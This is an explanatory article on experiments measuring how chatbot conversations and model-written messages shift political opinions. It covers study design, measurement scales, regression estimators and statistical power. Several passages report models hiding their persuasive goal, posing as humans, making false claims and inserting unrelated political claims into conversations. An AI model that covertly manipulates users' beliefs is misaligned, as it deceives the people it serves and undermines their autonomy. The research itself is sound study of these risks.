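# Persuasion by language-model-generated messages and the measurement of opinion change

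## Machine-written persuasion and opinion change: background

Machine-written persuasion is the use of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change people's opinions by arguing for one side of an issue. Researchers study it mainly through experiments that record people's opinions before and after they read the model's argument or discuss the issue with it. The main experiments date from the end of 2022 onwards, but their methods come from older research on political campaigns.

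*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual procedure. Adults in Britain joined a paid online study and rated their agreement with a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a partner that argued for the proposal, and they could answer back, ask for evidence or change the subject. After about six exchanges and 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. The researchers collected thousands of these conversations on ten UK policy proposals, and did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic instead. In the first two studies of the series, people who had talked with a persuading model finished 13.9 percentage points (pp) higher on the agreement scale than the controls.

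Other trials replace the conversation with a static message, which people read but cannot reply to. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, gave some participants a model-written argument for a policy, such as a public smoking ban, and gave the control group a text on an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

The control group is needed because people asked the same question twice may change their answers even if they haven't seen an argument. They may reconsider, forget what they said, or drift back from an extreme first answer. These changes happen in both groups. Because participants are assigned at random, the two groups should also be similar in age, politics and starting opinion, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. A gap between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance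 is therefore evidence that the argument caused it. This design is called a randomised survey experiment. Many of the studies are also preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before they saw the data.

The average of 13.9 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a minority moved a lot. In this literature, "attitude" means a person's stated degree of support for a policy, candidate or claim, so researchers have to infer conviction from the answers people give.

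### Models, prompts and post-training

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next word or part of a word. At this stage, the model can continue a passage but is poor at conversation. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which is further training on example dialogues and on people's judgements of which replies are better.

The political positions a chatbot expresses depend partly on choices its developer made during post-training, the stage that follows initial training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large American election survey to versions of three models from before and after post-training. The earlier versions mostly gave answers near the political centre, while all three later versions gave answers close to those of the average respondent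 who identified as a strong Democrat.

People steer a finished model with prompts. A prompt is the text the model responds to, such as a question typed into a chatbot. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. In a persuasion experiment, the system prompt specifies which side of the issue the model should argue for (its stance) and may include a recommended strategy.

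Aldahoul and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of this instruction. About 1,500 Americans held three-minute conversations with models about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and then said whether they supported or opposed a specific proposal. In one condition, the system prompt told the model to argue an assigned side. In another, the same models were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The instruction to argue raised the share of participants who took the model's side by 10.6 percentage points compared with the natural conversations. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked models with a measured lean on each topic. Three minutes is short, though, and a model's lean might affect opinions over months of use.

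### The advertising yardstick

Campaign advertisements are the usual comparison for judging whether 13.9 points is a large effect. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck repeated one experiment week after week during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Across 59 experiments, 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, the average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They also looked hard for circumstances in which advertisements work much better, but found little. Attack and promotional advertisements had similar effects, and the effects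 were also similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed a larger collection of tests, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. It was the complete archive of tests that the company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, so no campaign could leave out its failures. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 pp in the 2018 races below presidential level, by 1.2 pp in the equivalent races of 2020, and by 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race. Together, the two studies put the effect of one advertisement on vote choice at roughly 1 to 2 pp.

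These figures probably overstate the effect of advertising. Participants in a survey experiment watch what they are shown and answer questions immediately afterwards, whereas voters at home can leave the room. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field. Their appendix, with a figure since corrected in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, compares an average survey effect of 1.51 points in the lower-level races of 2020 with a field effect of 0.015, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Kalla and Broockman concluded from 49 field experiments with real campaigns that, in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, campaign contact almost always fails to persuade a meaningful number of voters.

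The results for language models look very large by comparison. A shift of 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, less than a tenth of what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. But the comparison favors the language models, because most Americans had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016, and few people hold opinions that firm about a single policy proposal. A 14-minute conversation also takes far more of a person's time than one advertisement.

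More direct comparisons of chatbots and video advertisements disagree. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland in which conversations with a model shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), cites a study by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that found chatbots only about as persuasive per person as human-made video advertisements. The advertising figures are therefore a good guide to how hard it is to move votes, but a weaker guide to how much better or worse a chatbot would do.

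### From short messages to long conversations

The first experiments tested short texts. In November and December 2022, Bai and colleagues found that messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, early OpenAI models, raised support for policies by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. Argyle et al. (2025) ran two experiments in May 2024, each with fewer than 2,000 people, and found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But in a much larger project between December 2024 and May 2025, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, depending on the model. (The preprint reports 76,977 participants; Simon, describing the published study, gives more than 42,000.)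 By 2026, researchers were comparing models with debating champions and professional canvassers instead of crowd workers, and the most capable models were more persuasive than these experts. In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported a field experiment in which a chatbot worked its arguments into people's everyday use and hardly changed their views.

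### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers mostly define persuasion broadly. Noels and colleagues define it as any deliberate effort to move what someone thinks, feels or does toward a goal chosen beforehand. This covers both honest argument and deception, which suits how opinion change is measured, because a 0–100 scale gives the same reading whether sound evidence or an invented statistic moved the person. The definition also requires intent, so a model that nobody has told to argue for anything does not persuade, even if its users' opinions drift toward its own leaning.

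Many people prefer a narrower definition of persuasion. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, uses the word only for changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. For example, a chatbot persuades people if it sets out the case for a carbon tax, but manipulates them if it makes up a study to support one. The distinction is intuitive, though Simon notes that people often conflate the two. It is hard to apply to language models for several reasons, the first being that it assumes the audience can inspect the arguments.

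In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a typical conversation, more than anyone would check in a quarter of an hour. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The claims were in plain view and anyone could have looked them up afterwards, as with most political argument, and perhaps that is all that "reasons they can inspect" requires. But if the freedom to reject a bad reason matters because people use it, this result suggests that being able to inspect the reasons may not be enough.

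Deception also seems to require someone who intends to deceive. If an operator instructs a model to use plenty of facts and the model produces a wrong figure that the operator neither wanted nor noticed, someone who defines manipulation by the operator's purpose will call this a mistake. Someone more concerned with the effect on the listener, who now supports a policy because of a falsehood, may see no important difference from a lie. The two views also suggest different remedies, since a rule against deceptive instructions would not address accidental falsehoods.

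A hidden purpose raises a separate problem because it can accompany arguments that are entirely true. Velez and colleagues instructed their chatbot to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. Users could weigh each argument, but they could not allow for the chatbot's assignment as they would for the aims of a salesman or a party leaflet. This looks like manipulation, although the deception concerns the speaker's role and not the arguments. The researchers also cite a cruder case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They see it as an illustration of the fear that a company could use system prompts or training to steer the beliefs of millions of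 users.

Concealment comes in degrees, however, and the experiments themselves involve some. When Bai and colleagues asked readers of model-written messages who had probably written them, 94.4% chose something other than an AI program. Few would call an argument for a smoking ban manipulative just because its readers didn't realize a model had written it.

An advocate who uses only true statements can still mislead by omitting others, yet advocates are expected to be selective. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading, and they would judge machine persuasion by whether it is better or worse than the messages it displaces. That standard is sensible for policy, but it does not settle how much selectivity is acceptable. A strict rule against one-sidedness would exclude nearly every campaign advertisement, while a lenient one would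 allow a model to create a false impression from carefully chosen facts.

Some techniques fit neither half of Simon's distinction. One is commitment escalation, in which the persuader gets someone to agree to a small request and then builds on that agreement to make a larger one. In a fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated the AI higher on this technique than they rated professional canvassers, although such ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Such a request need not contain any falsehood, but the earlier agreement is not evidence that the charity spends its money well.

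## How a model is instructed to argue for a position

The instruction for a persuasive message can be very short. In their smoking study, Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3 to try its best to write about 200 words that could persuade a reader to agree with the idea: "We should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." This request specifies a task, a length and a stance, and later studies have mostly kept these elements and added to them.

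The stance matters most because it is also the statement that the persuadee rates, so its exact wording determines who counts as an opponent. One statement in the 707-issue project of 2025 was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Someone who wants net zero but not at a higher cost of living will give this a low rating. A model could raise the rating by arguing that the higher costs are worth paying or that costs will not rise, and the rating alone would not reveal which argument had worked.

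A message's length limits how many arguments it can contain, so researchers who compare authors try to hold length constant. Models follow a requested length only roughly. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for about 250 words on an assault weapons ban and got 285 on average.

Some instructions give the model a persona, or character to play. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican, to leave out anything that would reveal the party, and to come across as human. Other instructions add a rhetorical strategy. In the 2026 experiments on attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by providing information, one of eight strategies from the 707-issue project. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across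 Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned conversations to that strategy or to a plain request to persuade.

Conversations need further instructions because nobody knows in advance what the participant will say. In the 707-issue project, the researchers told the models to start with a greeting, not to reveal their goal, and to push people who already agreed toward stronger agreement. The last instruction affects the measured average because many participants already agree with the model's position at the start.

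### Who hears which side

In the simplest design, every participant receives arguments for the same side. In the smoking study, every persuasive message argued for the ban. Earlier experiments by Buchanan, Kreps, Goldstein and their colleagues, some of them on propaganda written by GPT-3, did the same. In the partisan study, Hackenburg and colleagues say these experiments used basic prompts and tried to move people of all political beliefs toward one viewpoint. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but newer work still uses the design. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues had four models talk to Americans about one of two policies. Every chatbot discussing the first argued that immigrants in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, and every chatbot discussing the second argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

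A same-side design resembles a real campaign because it gives everybody the same message. Its average effect estimates how far opinion would move if the whole sample heard that message. But the average includes people who already agreed and had little room to agree more strongly.

The second rule assigns each person the side opposite to their prior view. Chen and colleagues switched to it in November 2025, with 6,157 participants and newer models. The survey asked for an opinion first and offered no neutral answer, so the chatbot always had a position to oppose. Every participant could now shift toward the chatbot's side, and the study covered both sides of each policy, which the August experiment had not. However, the result no longer describes a campaign, because no campaign argues for a higher minimum wage to half the public and against it to the rest. The setup is closer to the one Velez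 and colleagues studied, in which a chatbot quietly contradicts each of its users.

The choice of rule can change the reported effect substantially. In the 707-issue project, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 pp across all participants and 15.2 pp among those who had initially disagreed. A study that recruited only opponents would therefore have reported an effect about 60% larger for the same models and instructions. People who compare published effects often overlook this.

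Bai and colleagues, however, found that the model-written messages worked better on readers who already leaned toward the policy than on opponents. Perhaps a short text can remind sympathisers of their reasons but does little to answer an opponent's objections, whereas a conversation can do both. Neither study tests that explanation.

A third rule is to name a party and let the model argue that party's side. A party would use the technology this way, but the result is hard to interpret. If a "Republican" message against vaccine mandates moves Republican readers, the cause could be the position, which they already favored, or the Republican way of putting it. The 2025 partisan study avoided this problem by varying position and persona separately. Its Republican persona argued for vaccine mandates in one condition and against them in another, as did its Democratic persona.

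### Choosing the issues

A person whose support starts at 97 out of 100 can rise by only three points, however good the argument. Researchers call this limit a ceiling effect, and they call the same limit at the bottom of the scale a floor effect. Both make a message look weaker than it is. Issues with moderate average support leave room for opinions to move in either direction.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, chose ten US issues from an earlier study of short political messages by Tappin and colleagues. Data from that study let them check that people's opinions on each issue could change and that neither Democrats nor Republicans were, on average, close to an extreme. The issues included work requirements for Medicaid, assisted suicide, border restrictions and the abolition of the electoral college.

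The 707-issue project began with ten UK issues, chosen from YouGov polls by similar criteria. To expand the set, the researchers collected 611 topics from the YouGov website and had GPT-4o remove those that were irrelevant to current politics, too specific to Britain or about named individuals, which left 384. Separately, they listed 15 policy areas and had GPT-4o divide each into six sub-topics and write two liberal and two conservative stances per sub-topic, which gave another 360. They then removed unclear or awkward statements by hand, leaving 697 to add to the original ten. The final set was still unbalanced, with about 49% of the stances leaning toward Labour, 31% toward the Conservatives and 20% toward neither.

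A one-sided set of policies makes some results hard to interpret. All the policies that Bai and colleagues tested involved more regulation, public spending or government action, and most were more popular with Democrats. The model's messages also moved Democrats more than Republicans, with an estimated gap of about five points between the strongest partisans on each side. This could mean that GPT-3 wrote in a way that suited Democrats, or that Democrats are easier to persuade of policies they like. The human-written messages showed a similar gap of about four points, which favours the second explanation. Testing conservative policies as well could have settled the question.

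Testing messages on moderate issues probably overstates how much the same messages would change opinions on abortion. Average support near the middle can reflect a deeply divided public, but it can also reflect one that has not thought much about the issue. In the 2024 study, the average message moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, but the effect was much larger for privatising veterans' healthcare than for ending affirmative action. The partisan study deliberately chose polarised issues because real influence operations target them, and it acknowledges that this may have made the effects smaller.

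### One instruction, many drafts

The same instruction produces a different text each time, because the model draws each word at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely ones. In the 2024 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but limited each draw to the 20 most likely candidates. They also worded the instruction in three slightly different ways, in case the results depended on a particular phrase, and used each wording once per model and issue.

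Individual messages varied more than models did. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was 3.4 percentage points between messages and only 1.0 between models after adjusting for model size. An experiment that tests one message per model may therefore mostly measure chance differences between messages. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by generating 50 messages for each of their first two policies and assigning each reader one at random. The 2024 study and the partisan study had only three messages for each combination of author, issue and side.

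This variation also lets a persuader generate several drafts and use the best. In the 707-issue project, researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, it chose from at least 12 candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 percentage points but of commercial models by only 0.6, possibly because the commercial models' candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much.

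### GPT-3 and lay writers

People can also choose which model-generated messages to use, and Bai and colleagues tested this in two of their three experiments. The three experiments had 4,829 participants in total and used models that are now several generations old.

In the first experiment, 1,203 Americans read about a public smoking ban. One group read a message by GPT-3. A second group read one of 50 messages by ordinary people, who were given the same request as the model and promised a $100 bonus for the most persuasive text. A third group read GPT-3 messages picked by 300 other people, who each chose the one they thought most persuasive out of five drafts. A control group read about something unrelated. Only supporters of the ban could write or pick messages. The second experiment repeated this for an assault weapons ban, with GPT-3.5 and 2,016 participants.

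The researchers measured support as the average of five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Before assigning anyone to a group, they excluded people who already scored above 95. Relative to the control group, the model's messages raised support by 3.6 points for the smoking ban and 1.8 points for the weapons ban, while the lay writers' messages raised it by 3.4 and 2.4 points. The difference between the model and the lay writers was not statistically significant in either experiment.

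The third experiment had no human writers and tested whether the effect held for other policies. Its 1,610 participants read about a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave or automatic voter registration, and their support rose by 3.2 points on average.

Letting people pick from five drafts helped little, if at all. The chosen messages moved opinion by 5.0 points on smoking and 2.4 on weapons. The pooled gain over random drafts was 0.9 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. If the drafts had varied by 3.4 points, as found in 2024, a perfect judge would have gained about 4 points by taking the best of five. The drafts probably varied less than that, given how small the effects were, but people still seem to be poor judges of which argument will persuade someone else.

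Bai and colleagues gave the smoking request to GPT-4 a year later, found the language very similar, and predicted that newer models would have much the same effect. That prediction now looks too cautious. The 707-issue project implies an effect of about 7 points for static 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, although it used British participants and different issues. The models' parity with lay writers in 2022 is best seen as a starting point.

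### Partisan personas and professional consultants

The partisan study tested whether a model persuades better when it sounds like the reader's own party, and how persuasive it is compared with professionals. In late 2023 it used GPT-4, which is also an old model by now. The 4,955 participants were Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Those outside the control group read three messages, one each on vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. The messages came from GPT-4 with a Democratic persona, GPT-4 with a Republican persona, GPT-4 without a persona, or one of eight political consultants.

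The personas made little difference overall. Messages with a persona from the reader's own party were not reliably more persuasive than messages with a persona from the other party or with no persona. The two exceptions were messages arguing that elections are rigged, where a matching persona beat a mismatched one by 4.3 points, and messages arguing against vaccine mandates, where the difference was 3.7 points.

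One reason may be that the instruction barely worked. *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* reports that 51% of people who read the Democratic persona's messages thought a Democrat had written them, compared with 45% of those who read messages from GPT-4 without a persona. For the Republican persona, the equivalent figures were 42% and 35%, so each persona shifted readers' guesses by only six or seven points. The study shows that asking for a persona while forbidding open party cues did not help much. It provides little evidence about a model that openly claims to be a fellow Republican, which earlier research suggests would be more persuasive.

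The comparison with the consultants gave a more striking result. The table shows GPT-4's lead in points out of 100. Negative numbers mean the consultants did better.

| Position argued | Persona matching the reader's party | No persona |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +6.7 | +4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +4.9 | +3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +5.9 | +6.3 |
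| Elections are not rigged | −1.6 | +0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | +1.2 | +1.5 |

GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the consultants on the three right-leaning positions, but none of the differences on the three left-leaning ones was distinguishable from zero. All eight consultants were Democrats because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they did not obviously put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they disagreed with.

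The left-leaning rows are therefore the fairer test, and in those GPT-4 was about level with the professionals. Even this result may overstate GPT-4's relative ability, because consultants normally work in teams and spend weeks on a text. Each consultant cell has only three messages, so the choice of drafts alone could shift any row by two or three points. The pattern across all three right-leaning rows is more reliable than the exact figure in any one of them.

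### What the stance leaves open

Bai and colleagues gave people and models the same request to argue for the same bans, but the messages differed in ways the request had not specified. The lay writers used "I" and similar words far more often, and readers rated their stories as more vivid. The models used more long words and more "we", and readers rated them as better informed, more logical and less angry. A study that tells a model only which position to argue therefore tests that position together with the model's default style, which comes from its training.

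The instruction also doesn't specify which arguments to use or how strongly to put them. A case for a smoking ban could rest on the health of bar staff, the cost to hospitals or the smell, and these will appeal to different readers. "We should enforce an assault weapons ban" could be argued in a mild policy memo or in a furious accusation against anyone who disagrees, so researchers who care about the difference have to specify the intensity separately.

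The usual check on the output doesn't detect such differences. In the 2024 study, the researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, on topic and mostly in favour of the assigned stance, so a lukewarm endorsement full of concessions would get full marks. The check did catch the failures of the smallest models, and messages from models that averaged two or less out of three had no measurable effect. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the largest models in the study, got full marks.

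The requests in these static-message studies neither asked the author to acknowledge the other side nor forbade it. The word limit may unintentionally discourage it, because a fair summary of the objections takes up space in a 200-word message. In a conversation, the persuadee can raise the objections, and the model then has to answer them or change the subject. The information strategy in the 707-issue project did mention opposing views, but only as common misconceptions for the model to correct with facts.

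## How opinion change is measured on a scale

The form of the policy question at the end of a persuasion experiment affects how large the result looks. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot raised support for in-state tuition for immigrants in the country illegally by 20 percentage points. In their 2026 experiments on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues found a rise of 13.9 points. Chen and colleagues counted the people who supported the policy, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged people's positions on a scale from 0 to 100, so the two figures don't show that the chatbots in the American experiment were more persuasive.

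### Questions and answer scales

The simplest measure is a yes/no question about whether a person supports the policy. The answer is easy to interpret and resembles a vote. But the question detects a change only when someone switches sides, so a firm opponent who becomes a doubtful one still answers "no".

An agreement scale with five or seven options, running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", captures some of that movement. Spread evenly over 0–100, five options are 25 points apart and seven are about 17 apart, so a person whose view shifts by ten points will often choose the same option again. The average over a large group can still change, because some people start close enough to the next option that a small shift changes their answer.

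Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale and then collapsed the answers into two categories, counting indifference as a lack of support. Collapsing the answers makes the results easy to read, but it loses information and can change how the models rank. In the minimum wage experiment, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models on the five-point scale, but on the two-category version it ranked above GPT-4.1, by 12.7 percentage points to 11.7. That gap is well within chance, which is a good reason to be cautious about both rankings.

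A slider from 0 to 100 lets people report small changes, but their opinions may be less precise than the numbers they choose, since few could explain why they chose 62 and not 65. Equal distances on the slider are also not necessarily equal changes of mind. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has gone from disagreeing to agreeing, which is a different kind of change from agreeing more strongly by moving from 85 to 95.

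Researchers can make the measurement more reliable by asking several questions and combining the answers into an index. In the 707-issue project, Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate, from 0 to 100, whether they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They reversed the "bad idea" answer so that a high number always meant support. If each answer has a random error of about 9 points, the average of three has an error of only about 5. The reversed question also reduces the distortion from people who agree with whatever they read. A participant who answers 90 to everything is scored 90, 10 and 90, which averages 63.

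An index has the drawback of combining answers to different questions. If it rises by 10 points, people may have moved by 10 on every question, or they may have moved by 30 on whether the policy would have good consequences without supporting it any more than before. Still, all these instruments record what a person thinks, unlike the scores that some researchers get by asking another model to judge a text.

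### Asking once or twice

Suppose two groups both start with average support of 45 out of 100. One group talks to a persuasive chatbot and ends at 56. The control group talks about something else and ends at 46. The persuasive effect is 10 points, which is the chatbot group's gain of 11 minus the 1 point the control group gained without hearing any argument. A researcher who looked only at the chatbot group would overstate the effect by a point.

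An after-only experiment would skip the opening question and compare 56 with 46. This comparison is valid because random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. Asking only once also avoids some problems. Someone who has just answered 30 may be reluctant to answer 50 15 minutes later, which would shrink the measured effect. Repeating the question may also reveal the study's purpose and prompt people to give the answer they think the researchers want.

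Most of the large experiments ask for participants' opinions both before and after the persuasion attempt, because the earlier answers make the estimate much more precise and show who started as an opponent. In the 707-issue project, participants also had to explain their opinion in writing before the conversation began. The control group did this too, so the comparison is fair, but the measured effect is for people who have just written down their reasons, which few people do before encountering a political argument.

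### What the control group does

The control participants in Chen and colleagues' experiments had no conversation. Most watched an unrelated video. Some in the minimum wage experiment had been assigned to watch a campaign video but saw a blank page because of a technical fault, so the researchers moved them into the control group. In the 707-issue project, most control participants chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as dogs, office work or iPhones.

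A neutral chat used as a control takes about as much time and effort as a persuasive one. If ten minutes with a friendly chatbot puts people in an agreeable mood, the mood affects both groups and cancels out. If the control group watched a video instead, the effect of the mood would be counted as persuasion. The choice of control probably matters little for an effect of 20 points, since a good mood is unlikely to change opinions about tuition fees that much, but it could matter a great deal for an effect of one or two points.

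Neither control accounts for the effect of thinking about the issue. A person who spends ten minutes on net zero may reach a new view through their own reflection, which a chat about dogs would not prompt. Aldahoul and colleagues came closer to controlling for this with their natural conversations, which covered the same political topics as the persuasive ones.

The size of the control group also matters. In the last study of the 707-issue project, about 1,100 controls served as the comparison for more than 5,000 people assigned to each of three main models. If the controls' average had been one point too low by chance, the estimated effect of every model would have been one point too high. The differences between the models would have stayed the same, because the control average cancels when one model's effect is subtracted from another's.

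### The estimator

Researchers usually estimate the persuasive effect with a regression, an equation that predicts each person's final answer:

post = a + t × treated + b × pre + covariates + error

Here "post" is the final answer and "pre" is the first one. "Treated" equals 1 for people who received the persuasion and 0 for controls. The covariates are other facts recorded beforehand, such as age or party, and the error is the part of the final answer that the rest of the equation doesn't predict. Fitting the equation means finding the values of a, t and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors, where t is the persuasive effect.

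In the invented experiment, if a is 5.5 and b is 0.9, then ignoring covariates, a person in the control group who starts at 45 has an expected final answer of 5.5 + 0.9 × 45 = 46. A treated person who starts at 45 has an expected final answer 10 points higher, at 56.

Suppose chance had put slightly more supportive people in the treated group, so that it started at 47. It would end at 57.8, and the raw difference between the groups would be 11.8. The regression attributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points of this to the 2-point difference at the start and still gives an effect of 10.

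Because b is less than 1, the equation also allows for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to move back toward the average when people answer again. A control who starts at 25 has an expected final answer of 28, a gain of 3 points with no argument. A control who starts at 75 has an expected final answer of 73. A before-and-after difference without a control group is therefore especially misleading for initial opponents, because a researcher would credit the chatbot with their upward drift.

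Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression of this basic form in the 707-issue project. The regression for the 2026 experiments needed more terms because the 18,978 conversations came from only 6,923 persuadees, and conversations that share a persuadee or a persuader are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore added a separate baseline for each persuadee and each persuader, along with terms for the policy and for the number of conversations the persuadee had already had.

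### Converting between units

To compare results from different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers. If answers in the invented experiment have an SD of 28, the 10-point effect is 10 / 28 = 0.36 SD. Velez and colleagues found that a single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income also shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034 SD. On a slider with an SD of 28, those shifts would be about 10 points and 1 point.

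The conversion depends on which group's SD the researcher uses. Answers vary less in a sample made up only of opponents, so the same 10 points becomes a larger number of SDs. With an SD of 20, it would be 0.5 SD. Dividing by the SD of the changes instead of the SD of the answers is a worse problem. If opening and final answers have a correlation of 0.94, the changes have an SD of only about 10, and the same effect becomes 1.0 SD. Anyone comparing standardised effects across papers needs to check which SD each paper divided by.

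Converting a change in points into a number of people who changed sides is harder still, because the number who cross the midpoint depends on where they started. If answers in the invented experiment follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about 44% of the controls end above 50, compared with 58% of the treated group, so the effect on a yes/no item is 14 percentage points. If instead half the participants start at 17 and half at 73, the starting average is still 45 and the SD is still 28. The treated participants end at 28 and 84 and the controls at 18 and 74. Nobody in either group has changed sides, so the effect is zero on the yes/no item even though it is 10 points on the slider.

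If a third of the sample starts just below 50, the midpoint of the scale, a modestly persuasive argument can turn many opponents into supporters. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. That share doesn't measure the AI's effect by itself, since some mild opponents would have crossed the midpoint after a chat about something else.

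Studies with yes/no outcomes sometimes report odds ratios, which readers often misinterpret. The odds of support are the share who support the policy divided by the share who do not. At 44% support, the odds are 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.79, and at 58% they are 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.38. Dividing the second odds by the first, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of about 1.76. Treated people were 32% more likely to support the policy, not 76%, because 58 is 32% more than 44.

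The same odds ratio can also produce very different percentage-point gains, depending on the starting level of support. An odds ratio of 1.76 raises support from 5% to 8.5%, a gain of 3.5 percentage points. The gain is about 14 points if support starts at 44%, and about 4 points if it starts at 90%. The average marginal effect summarizes such gains as a single number of percentage points. The researcher uses the fitted equation to predict each participant's chance of support with and without the treatment, then averages the differences. If a sample contained equal numbers of people with starting chances of 5%, 44% and 90%, the average marginal effect would be about 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting an ordinary linear regression to their two-category outcome, which gives the effect directly in percentage points.

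### How many people an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. A handy approximation for the number of people needed in each group, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, is:

n = 16 × (SD / effect)² × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the opening and final answers, and it is set to zero if the researchers ask only once. With an SD of 28, an effect of 10 points requires about 125 people per group. An effect of 1 point requires 100 times as many, or about 12,500, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

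Measuring opinions well at the start of the experiment greatly reduces the number of participants needed. Much of the variation in final answers comes from disagreements that existed before the experiment, and the regression can subtract the part that people's initial answers predict. The table shows how many participants are needed to detect an effect of 1 point.

| Correlation between opening and final answers | People needed per group |
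|---|---|
| No opening answer | 12,500 |
| 0.5 | 9,400 |
| 0.8 | 4,500 |
| 0.94 | 1,500 |

A correlation of 0.94 between people's first and second answers is very high. It is most plausible for an index of several questions asked twice within a short time. The correlation will be lower among treated people if the argument moves some of them a lot and others not at all.

Velez and colleagues found a covert effect of 0.034 SD in an experiment with 3,160 people in total. Detecting an effect that small with a single question at the end would take nearly 14,000 people per group. An experiment the size of theirs has a good chance of detecting it only if people's earlier answers predict their later ones very closely.

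Small experiments often fail to detect differences between two kinds of persuasion, even when they easily detect persuasion itself. In the 707-issue project, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion about 3 points more than a static message did. An experiment with 500 people per group, a standard deviation of 28 and no measure of opinion beforehand would miss a difference of that size about 60% of the time. A small study that finds no significant advantage for conversation is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

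Larger studies have the same limit when they compare smaller differences. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as they could rather than calculating a required sample size in advance, and aimed for about 1,000 conversations in each group with a human persuader. After they coached expert debaters between two of the studies, the debaters' effect rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). This interval includes no improvement, but it also includes a gain of 2.5 points, which would be substantial compared with the original effect of about 8.

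### Ceilings and initial opponents

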